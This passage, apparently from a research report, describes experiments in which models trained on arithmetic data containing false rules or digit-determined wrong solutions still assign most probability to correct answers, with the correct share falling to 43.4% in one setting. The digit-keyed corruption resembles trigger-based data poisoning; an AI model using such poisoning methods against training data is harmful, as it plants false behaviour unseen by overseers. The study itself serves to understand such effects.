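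One false rule received less probability than the correct solution at every model size, even though it was applied consistently. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct. The correct share was 55.6% in the largest model, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this result.

In a further experiment, one digit in each problem determined which incorrect solution appeared in training. In models with 474 million weights, the correct share fell to 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the incorrect solution was random. The correct solution still had nearly twice the probability of the incorrect one used in training, and the remaining probability was spread over other wrong solutions. The saved results can't show whether the models moved towards the false pattern or only became less confident in the correct solution.
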